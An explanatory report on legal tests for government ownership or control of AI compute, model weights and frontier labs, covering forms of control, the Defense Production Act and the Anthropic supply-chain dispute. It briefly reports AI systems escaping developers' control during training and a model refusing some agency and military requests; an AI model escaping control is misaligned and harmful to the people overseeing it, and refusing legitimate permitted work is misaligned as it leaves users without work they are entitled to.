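# Legal tests for state ownership or control of AI infrastructure on national security grounds

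## What state control of AI can mean and what a legal test must settle

State control of AI infrastructure is a government's power to own, direct or restrict the resources behind advanced AI systems. Compute is the chips, data centres and power supply that developers use to train and run those systems. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models of its time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes AI development as mostly private and subject to very little government oversight. A government that wants to intervene on national security grounds needs a legal power that covers the specific action it plans.

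Every such power comes with conditions, which together make up a legal test. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the subject was discussed mostly in AI safety circles and classified policy meetings until early 2026, when the United States Department of War threatened Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with compulsion over the military use of its AI. The article warns that the word "nationalisation" can hide the practical issues of who has custody of a system, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision. The answers depend on whether the state seeks control of a building, a file or a company and its staff.

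### Compute, weights and the lab

A data centre is land, buildings and equipment. Officials can find it, lock the gate and return it later, and property law has a category for every part of it. The difficulty is that many parties can have rights in it. One example is the campus at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses. Lancium, a data centre developer, lets the 900 acres on a ground lease, as Bisnow reported. The company Crusoe runs the facility, and Oracle leases it for 15 years, according to The Decoder. Oracle also owns the chips, according to the research group Epoch AI, which puts the site at 824 megawatts and about $31.2 billion. An order against "OpenAI's data centre" would name a company that owns neither the land nor the chips, while an order against the whole campus might also cover Microsoft, which Fortune (2026) places on the same tract.

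Split ownership also lets the state control a lab indirectly. If a lab rents its compute, the state can stop it by giving an order to the cloud company instead of the lab. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become something like regulators for this reason. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent some years on the technical side of a frontier lab, estimates that new chip orders take months or years, whereas a government could repurpose an existing data centre within weeks if the recipient knows how to run it.

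Weights are information, so copying them takes nothing physical from the owner. The owner's legal right in them is less clear. Copyright is a poor fit. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* argues that technical function dictates each number, leaving no room for the originality copyright requires. It suggests that the European Union's separate database right is a stronger candidate. Drazdauskas (2025), in *Artificial neural network as an object of legal relationships*, agrees that weights can qualify as databases, though not in all jurisdictions.

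*Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) reports that in practice AI companies treat unreleased weights as trade secrets, mainly because secrecy is so easy to maintain, but also because a patent would force them to disclose the invention, in as little as 18 months. It says only that weights "potentially" qualify as trade secrets in law. The usual conditions, set out in *Developing and protecting AI systems* by WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, are that the information has value because others do not know it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

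Model weights are an odd thing to seize because they can be copied. A government that copies them leaves the company with a working model but without exclusive possession, and if the government guards its copy badly, a leak can destroy the value for both. The state may instead forbid the company to release or export the weights, or order it to delete them, and each of these orders causes a different harm. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Timing matters more for weights than for a building, because an order to the developer cannot recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

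A state that acquires a frontier lab's shares gains control of everything the company owns, including its contracts and secrets, but the employees can still resign. This is a serious gap, because much of the lab's value is in what they know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers, with techniques and design know-how, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' minds. As a measure of how fast this know-how advances, it reports that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A government that had the current weights but none of the people who could build the next model would therefore soon have an outdated model.

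jhallard makes the same point from experience. A government can install new leadership, but it cannot make a researcher "sprint 80 hours a week". There is a counterweight, which jhallard concedes. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and a company that now depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers could come to depend on 15 executives, whom governments find much easier to pressure. The numbers are illustrative and nobody knows how far the automation will go, but the legal position of employees would matter less if it went far.

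### Forms of control

The forms below run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form | What it involves | Who holds title | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The company must give the state information about its models, tests or compute | The company | The company |
| Order to supply | The company must serve the state, or serve it before other customers | The company | The state on that order, the company on the rest |
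| Restriction on transfer | The company may not sell, export or release a named asset without permission | The company | The company on its own use, the state on who else may have the asset |
| Veto right | The state may block named decisions, for instance through a golden share, which carries this right whatever its economic stake | The company | The company, unless the state objects |
| Shareholding | The state owns part of the company | The company holds the assets; the state and others hold the shares | The board, which the state influences through its votes |
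| Trusteeship | The state manages a company whose owners keep their title but lose their control | The existing owners | The state's trustee |
| Requisition | The state compulsorily takes property, or its use, for a public need, often for a limited time | The owner, if the state takes only the use; otherwise the state | The state, while it holds the property |
| Nationalisation | A law transfers ownership of a company or its assets to the state | The state | The state |

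Trusteeship puts officials in charge of a company as a going concern, including its contracts and staff, while requisition puts them in charge of only a building or a set of machines. After a requisition, the company continues to operate with what it has left.

UNCTAD's *Expropriation*, a study by the United Nations trade and development body, mostly reserves "nationalisation" for takings across an industry or a whole economy. It uses "expropriation" for the taking of a particular enterprise or property, but notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. Writers on AI, however, speak of nationalising a single lab.

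The ranking is a rule of thumb, since an owner would probably rather lose one hall of servers for a week than live with a permanent veto over every product release. Lighter measures can also add up to a heavy one. UNCTAD describes indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the title but loses control of the property, or all or most of its value. It also describes a "creeping" variety, in which a series of separate state acts produces that result over time. In Hastings-Woodhouse's AI example, the United States government takes control of the distribution of compute and gives most of it to its own project, so private labs can no longer train frontier models. The labs' ownership would not change, but the outcome could still resemble nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that whether existing law would permit this is contested.

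A commentator in the Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control of AI in stages, starting with mandatory reporting and model evaluations, then required permission for certain releases, then classified development and priority access for the state. Formal takeover would become a serious option only if the government found those measures inadequate, or after a crisis. This is one person's forecast, but it has a sound basis, since a direct takeover raises questions about compensation, liability and constitutional limits that nobody could resolve quickly.

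### Six questions

Whatever form the control takes, a legal test has to settle six matters.

1. **Power.** Which provision allows this step, and does it cover this kind of asset?
2. **Trigger.** What facts must someone find before the state may use the power? These facts are the security trigger.
3. **Necessity.** Would a less intrusive measure meet the threat? A necessity test bars the heavier measure if the answer is yes.
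4. **Finding and review.** Who decides that the facts exist, and who can check that decision?
5. **Compensation.** What does the state pay, and to whom?
6. **End.** When does control stop? A sunset is a date on which a power or measure lapses unless someone renews it.

The list requires more than general international law does. UNCTAD gives four conditions for a lawful taking: a public purpose, no discrimination, due process of law and compensation. These conditions don't require the state to try a milder measure first or to return the property by a set date, so an owner who wants either protection needs another legal basis for it.

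Suppose a cyberattack wipes the machines that run a government's network defences, and the ministry in charge wants a private data centre for 90 days. A developer owns the land, an operator runs the data halls, a cloud company owns the chips, and a frontier lab is halfway through training a model on them.

The ministry's lawyers first determine what power the statute grants. If it allows only orders to supply, the operator stays in charge and sells the ministry computing time ahead of other customers. If it allows requisition, officials may take over the data halls. A power over land and equipment does not obviously extend to the lab's partly trained model weights, even though they are stored on the same machines, and it does not oblige the operator's engineers to work for the ministry.

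The legal test must also define the trigger. The statute might require only "a threat to national security". The attack plainly is one, so the ministry would not have to prove anything about this particular site. A narrower statute might require the loss of a named public function that the ministry cannot restore with its own equipment, which would tie the attack to the need for the machines.

Whether state control is necessary depends on the alternatives. The ministry might be able to rent capacity on the open market, or manage with a tenth of the chips or only 20 days of control. If a willing supplier has machines free next week, the state doesn't need to control this data centre unless a week is too long to wait.

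The minister then signs a finding based on secret intelligence, and the operator asks a judge to review it. A hearing before entry may delay the ministry during the days that matter most, but a court that takes four months will rule after the machines have been returned. It also matters greatly whether the judge asks if the minister honestly believed the facts, if there were reasonable grounds for believing them, or if they were true.

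The obvious starting point for compensation is rent for the 90 days. But the lab has also lost a training run and perhaps a lead over its competitors, which makes the taking hard to price. The law must also specify how the landowner, the operator, the cloud company and the lab divide whatever the state pays.

The ministry must return the data halls after 90 days unless the law allows a renewal. The limit may be a formality if the minister can renew the order without a vote in parliament. The halls can be returned much as they were, but the order's expiry doesn't recover any model weights that officials copied from the lab. The order therefore also needs to require that the copies be deleted and give an inspector the power to check.

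### Under-control and capture

Under-control means that the state cannot act against a real threat, or acts too late. In the example, the statute might cover factories and ships but not data centres, or the judge might give permission only after the attackers have moved on to the power grid. A state that has the legal power to act can still fail because it lacks information. The Cairo Review describes regulators who learn about a major training run or jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves.

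Capture occurs when a public power serves officials, incumbents or other private interests instead of its stated purpose. The minister might pick this data centre because the lab inside competes with a friend's company, or keep the machines after the emergency to watch political opponents. Capture can also happen without deliberate abuse. jhallard observes that defence firms win contracts partly because of where their factories create jobs and which programmes have champions in Congress, and AI labs that depend on the state could come to be chosen in the same way. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs, an extreme form of capture, among the emergencies a state-run AI project should plan for.

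A government may act in time and in good faith and still do damage. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure state project could harm national security more than leaving development where it is. A better-worded statute can only partly prevent such incompetence.

The wording of a legal test affects both under-control and capture, often in opposite directions. A vague trigger, no hearing before entry and easy renewal would all help the ministry reach the data centre in time, but they would help a minister with other motives just as much. Some safeguards slow the response very little. A reporting duty lets officials learn of a threat earlier without giving the state anyone's property, and a rule that officials must delete copied weights on day 90 does not delay what they do on day one.

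## Security reasons for public control and the case against it

A security trigger has to specify a threat, and supporters of public control of AI worry about at least six. The armed forces may lose access to a model they depend on. A foreign state may steal model weights, or it may control a supplier. Attackers may use a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Developers may lose control of their own systems, and a company may grow powerful enough to rival the state.

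A government has milder tools than ownership for each of these threats. It can sign a contract, require a licence before a lab trains or releases a model, or impose binding rules on how the lab guards its weights. Ownership adds the right to make decisions that the contract, licence or rules do not cover. Whether the state needs that right depends on the threat.

### Proposals for a government project

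In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the United States needed a government-led programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Faster, Please's *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes his scenario, in which the labs and the leading cloud providers voluntarily join a consortium run by the government. The same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites that call as a sign that the government may seek more control.

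Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has shown sympathy for the idea without asking for it. Futurism reported that in March 2026 he said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. In November 2025 he had suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains from it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports a claim by Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about government intervention in order to shift their legal liabilities and stabilise their finances. Karp is not a neutral source, because Palantir also sells to the state.

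Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, propose that the United States build its own data centres and models, staffed by public employees, alongside the private ones, and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. They think it is risky for national security to depend on a few dominant companies, and they attribute failures such as the botched launch of the Affordable Care Act website to the government's habit of contracting out. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* that position papers of this kind often contain misunderstandings and ideas that are six months out of date. A public project would have to keep up with the same pace of change.

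The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the state cannot leave in the hands of oligarchs. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the owners should get nothing for their companies. He called the matter a "sovereignty question" and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

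Ackerman had set out his reasoning a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He argues that AI is too important for a few billionaires to own, since the companies themselves describe it as vital to national security. He expects an investment bubble to burst and the companies to ask for a bailout. The government could then set contract prices just short of confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. He concedes that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation.

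Ackerman also writes that his side doesn't have to believe the industry's security claims to use them against it. That may work in a political campaign, but it would seriously weaken a legal case, because an official who signs a security finding has to believe the threat is real. A company's insolvency is not in itself a security threat. Ackerman would also redefine national security as the preservation and advance of democracy, a test so broad that a government of any party could claim to meet it.

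Of these proposals, only Ackerman's would take companies from unwilling owners. A voluntary consortium or a new public data centre needs money and consent, so most of the legal test for compulsory control doesn't apply to it.

### Supply, theft and foreign control

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a recent example of the supply problem. Anthropic would not sign a contract unless the department promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained that the department was "dependent on this one provider" and that the provider wanted to insert its policy preferences into an operation, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). But dependence on one supplier is a reason to find a second, and the Pentagon had alternatives. Forever Wars notes that in July 2025 it had awarded contracts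 worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic.

A second supplier doesn't help the government if every lab withholds its best model. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said no when asked whether the company's government contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She added, "We control which models we deploy". An order to supply might cover a model that already exists, but ownership would also let the state decide what the lab builds next.

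*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a national project may be the most secure against theft, since it can apply strict personnel, physical and cybersecurity standards, followed by an allied public-private partnership and then a corporate project. Such standards would help, but a government can also impose them on a company it doesn't own, as it does when it requires security clearances for classified work. Ownership would mainly make enforcement faster, since officials could replace a careless manager without first proving a breach. But if the state merged several labs into one project, a single theft could expose the work of all of them.

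Foreign control is a more pressing worry for countries that have no frontier lab. In September 2026 Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Il Foglio objects that state intervention is not the same as technological sovereignty, which means keeping data under Italian governance and making systems secure and verifiable. Private Italian or European companies could in theory provide that. Italy has no legal power to nationalise a company in California, so it has to build its own systems, buy from someone else or set conditions for the foreign supplier. A country that does have a lab can block a foreign takeover, which costs far less than buying the lab itself.

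### Misuse, loss of control and private power

The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* treats some AI product releases as national security events. It warns that AI will speed up the creation of new biological weapons and that the United States is not ready to keep such capabilities from its adversaries. The most direct remedy is to require labs to get permission before releasing a dangerous model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues from history that governments take control of the strategic uses of every technology that changes the balance of state power, but leave the underlying science alone. For example, private companies built the telephone networks, and the state later regulated them and required access for national security. The claim about every such technology is sweeping, but the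 paper's examples favour government control of how a technology is used.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a government project with other possible futures. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. The ratings below are their own judgements.

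| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project: the government races to build advanced AI and dominate its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: private labs continue with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Off switch and halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI work together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
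| Threat of sabotage: states hold back each other's projects by threatening to disrupt them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A national project does much better than the light-touch scenario on misuse because it can apply safeguards centrally and fewer people get hold of the models. But the comparison assumes that private labs stay loosely supervised, so it doesn't measure what ownership would add to strict licensing. The off-switch scenario gets the same low rating for misuse risk through monitoring and restriction.

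Loss of control is harder to address by licensing releases, because a system could escape its developers' control during training or internal use. The state would need the power to stop work inside the lab quickly. Barnett and Scher see one advantage in a central project, since a government could more easily slow or halt development with fewer developers to coordinate. They still rate the danger as high, because the project would be rushed and have little time to notice problems. A government that takes over a lab to win a race has the same incentive to cut corners as the lab's previous managers.

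The state could have the same power to stop work without a change of owner if it issued a stop order and had on-site inspectors enforce it. The order would fail if the company hid the work. It would also fail if the managers obeyed but nobody could contain a system already out of control, and state ownership wouldn't solve that either.

Sam Altman has said he is "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) notes that he was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon at the time. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* also rejects "private sovereignty" over defence decisions, but recommends a partnership and opposes replacing private innovation with state control.

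Nationalisation would end a lab's independence and give its power to officials who already control an army and a police force. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that someone could misuse this concentration of power to undermine democracy. The utility-style rules that Sitaraman and Pascal favour would instead try to limit private power by promoting competition and preventing abuse. A legal test based on a company's power would also be hard to draft. A judge can check whether a company cut off the armed forces during an operation, but can do little to check a finding that it has become too powerful.

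### Sharing the wealth is a separate argument

Senator Bernie Sanders justifies his plan for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies by claiming that AI draws on humanity's "collective intelligence", according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). President Trump has floated a "partnership" through which Americans would benefit from the companies' success and, he said, come to like AI better. The partnership could mean paying company dividends to the public, according to Nusca's *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies* (2026). Whatever their economic merits, neither proposal can meet a security test, because paying dividends doesn't protect model weights or stop an attack.

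Political debate easily mixes the two arguments. Karp predicted in March 2026 that the state would nationalise the industry if it took white-collar jobs and also refused to support the military, as Futurism reported. Only the second complaint concerns national security. Reason remarks that the right calls such intervention national security and the left calls it democracy, while both want shares, board seats and vetoes. A legal test can separate the two arguments by requiring the government to explain how each right it acquires would reduce a named threat. The voting shares in Sanders's plan would give the state real influence over a lab, but influence alone would not meet that test.

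### The case against taking a lab

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes all of these proposals. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, from a "soft" version made up of equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks both start from the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that this would replace the process by which competitors discover what works. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

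Thierer's objection is strong against a permanent state champion but weaker against a brief emergency takeover, when the government isn't trying to pick the best technology. The government also needs a fallback for a company that breaks general rules. But his alternatives fit a necessity test well, because a government that has never tried a general rule will struggle to show that it needs to own the company.

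David Sacks, until recently the White House adviser on AI, fears how the state would use AI. He wrote in June 2026 that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way. According to Nusca, he called a central government AI more worrying than a central bank digital currency because it would have even more power over information, decisions and behaviour. He was responding to Sanders's plan, but the warning applies equally to a project with a security purpose. Sacks had also said in June 2025 that losing the AI race would shift the balance of power against the United States. Forever Wars uses that remark as evidence for expropriation, but a person can accept that AI is vital to national security and still oppose state ownership.

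A government project could also create a new security threat by alarming other governments. Barnett and Scher expect that other countries would see it as a weapons programme, and that China might join the race or threaten sabotage.

jhallard offers the most detailed argument that coercion would fail on its own terms. In this scenario the government first obtains an existing model, which competitors overtake within a quarter. It then demands the latest one and finds that the model itself refuses some military and surveillance tasks, so it compels the lab to retrain it. The lab delivers, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and the reorganisation slows everyone else. Investors start to worry that the state will seize what they are paying for, just as the lab needs new money to honour huge contracts for compute. The government steps in with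 loan guarantees and takes board seats in return. Security clearances divide the staff, customers drift away, and the state ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This thought experiment is by jhallard, a former lab employee, who says that the specifics are invented and that many will turn out to be wrong. Some of the background is real. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there can move freely between employers. Meta lured top researchers with enormous pay packages but had not regained a place among the leading American labs when jhallard wrote. But Meta's trouble shows only that talent is hard to assemble. Nobody has measured how many researchers would leave after a government takeover, and some might stay out of patriotism or because the government still had the best computers. jhallard adds that a government might lose less by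 taking control if it waited for labs to automate more of their research.

The argument also matters more for some threats than for others. A government that takes control of a lab to get the best model for cyberwarfare will fail if the lab falls behind. jhallard accepts that many military systems need reliability more than the newest model, so a slower lab could still serve them. If the aim is to stop a dangerous training run, a slowdown does not defeat it.

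### Which threats could justify ownership

The risk of losing control of AI is the strongest security reason for public control, provided that the danger lies inside the lab, seems likely to last, and has continued despite an order to stop. Even then, trusteeship might be enough, because the state needs authority over the lab's work but has no obvious need for its future profits. The government should also have to show that it intends to make the work safer, since it could use the same takeover to speed up an AI race.

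The need for assured supply could justify state ownership of a lab if the armed forces depended on something only that lab could provide and an order to supply it had failed. The government would also need a credible plan to keep the lab working afterwards, which would be hard to produce while so much depends on the staff, as jhallard's argument implies. A public data centre is much easier to justify on supply grounds because the state can build one without taking it from a private owner. The risk of model weights being stolen could justify a takeover only if the lab had repeatedly broken binding security rules and the state could guard the weights better.

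The other three threats support narrower control. Misuse is a reason to restrict release and, in an extreme case, to place a particular set of weights in state custody. A veto over foreign purchases and conditions on foreign suppliers address foreign control more directly than owning a lab does. Private power is a reason for competition law, utility-style regulation, and public alternatives that make the state less dependent on any one company.

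## Orders to supply the government under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the main legal basis in the United States for ordering companies to supply the government. Congress passed it to boost production for the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for many other purposes, including medical supplies and energy. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic but punished the company under other laws instead, so no court has decided what the government can require of a frontier lab under the Act.

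### What the Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers of compulsion, Title III lets the government pay for production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the powers in 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), the core of Title I. One lets the president give a government contract priority over a company's other work if he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Such a contract is called a rated order. For an AI company, a rated order would put government requests to a model ahead of other customers' requests. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software and IT services.

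The president may also require any company he finds capable of performing a contract to accept and perform it, and he may allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate. The government used these powers during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, and the Trump and Biden administrations used them during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect vaccines and test kits. Rozenshtein nonetheless calls these powers largely untested, citing James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

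Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the prison term is a serious penalty for its executives. If a company obeys, the Act bars its customers from claiming damages for delays the order caused.

The legal test for a rated order is very easy to meet. An order need only be "appropriate", so the president doesn't have to show that the government would otherwise go without the product. The statute also defines national defence broadly, covering military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. A rated order for a model that finds flaws in power station software would easily fall within that definition.

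Critics from different political camps have noticed this breadth. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" lets presidents subsidise favoured industries. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) suggests that a truly socialist president should read the Act carefully.

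Title I sets a stricter test for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under 50 U.S.C. 4511(b), the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the normal civilian market so much that it causes "appreciable hardship". The test applies to a plan to ration AI chips across the economy, but not to a single rated order for access to a model.

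Under Title III, the government may buy goods, promise to buy them later or help finance a factory, and the Pentagon has also used the title to buy shares. Section 303 normally requires the president to find that the product is essential to national defence, that industry will not supply it in time without help, and that the chosen support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. The Act therefore requires more justification for offering a company money than for giving it a rated order.

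The president can waive much of this in an emergency. On 22 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* notes that fuel prices had surged after the attack on Iran in February, and that the United States was already the world's largest crude producer. According to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), the order waived statutory requirements and let the Secretary of War make purchases and provide financial support. A president could use the same route to finance a data centre or a chip factory, and a willing owner would have little reason to object.

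Title VII lets the government demand reports and records, including for studies of the industrial base. It also permits voluntary agreements between competitors, with some protection from antitrust law, when conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Trump made a finding in those words in June 2026 to expand the supply of munitions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

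The information power is the only one that a president has used to regulate frontier labs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities, the results of red-team tests (attempts to make a model misbehave) and who held the model weights. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans had called even these reporting requirements overreach, and a Title I order would be far more coercive.

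### The dispute with Anthropic

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means to enforce these limits.

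In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

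Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Both Rozenshtein and the court observed that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

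Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government chose to exclude Anthropic. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and ordered everyone who does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about their contract talks to say "we are very close here".

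Two statutes allow the Pentagon to exclude risky suppliers, and it had used both against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in that case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that this means covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the record showed that the company could not access, alter or shut one down.

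The statute also requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth's papers contained those words but discussed no actual alternative, not even the obvious one of ending purchases of Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government in public, and had denied the company a hearing. She also concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic.

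In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a view closer to his. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US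 Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. It found "ample support" for the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

This designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the majority's view that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model after delivery. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had allegedly claimed a possible operation would break its terms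 of use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute, too, required malicious intent.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Less intrusive measures | The Pentagon did not properly consider any | The Pentagon showed that none was available |
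| Procedural failures | Serious | Harmless |
| Reason for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about intent, but it explains the rest of the table less well, since both cases arose from the same events. Lin looked for evidence that the Pentagon had considered alternatives and found only formulaic language. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and, as Steptoe reports, resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

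The refusals were weak evidence. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic promptly worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court relied on such refusals although Anthropic had since resolved them. The court's broader worry, that nobody can fully predict how a model will behave, is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier lab's models.

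On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In California the permanent injunction stands, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action there after the September ruling. Meanwhile, the statute on which the government won still lets it keep Anthropic out of defence contracts.

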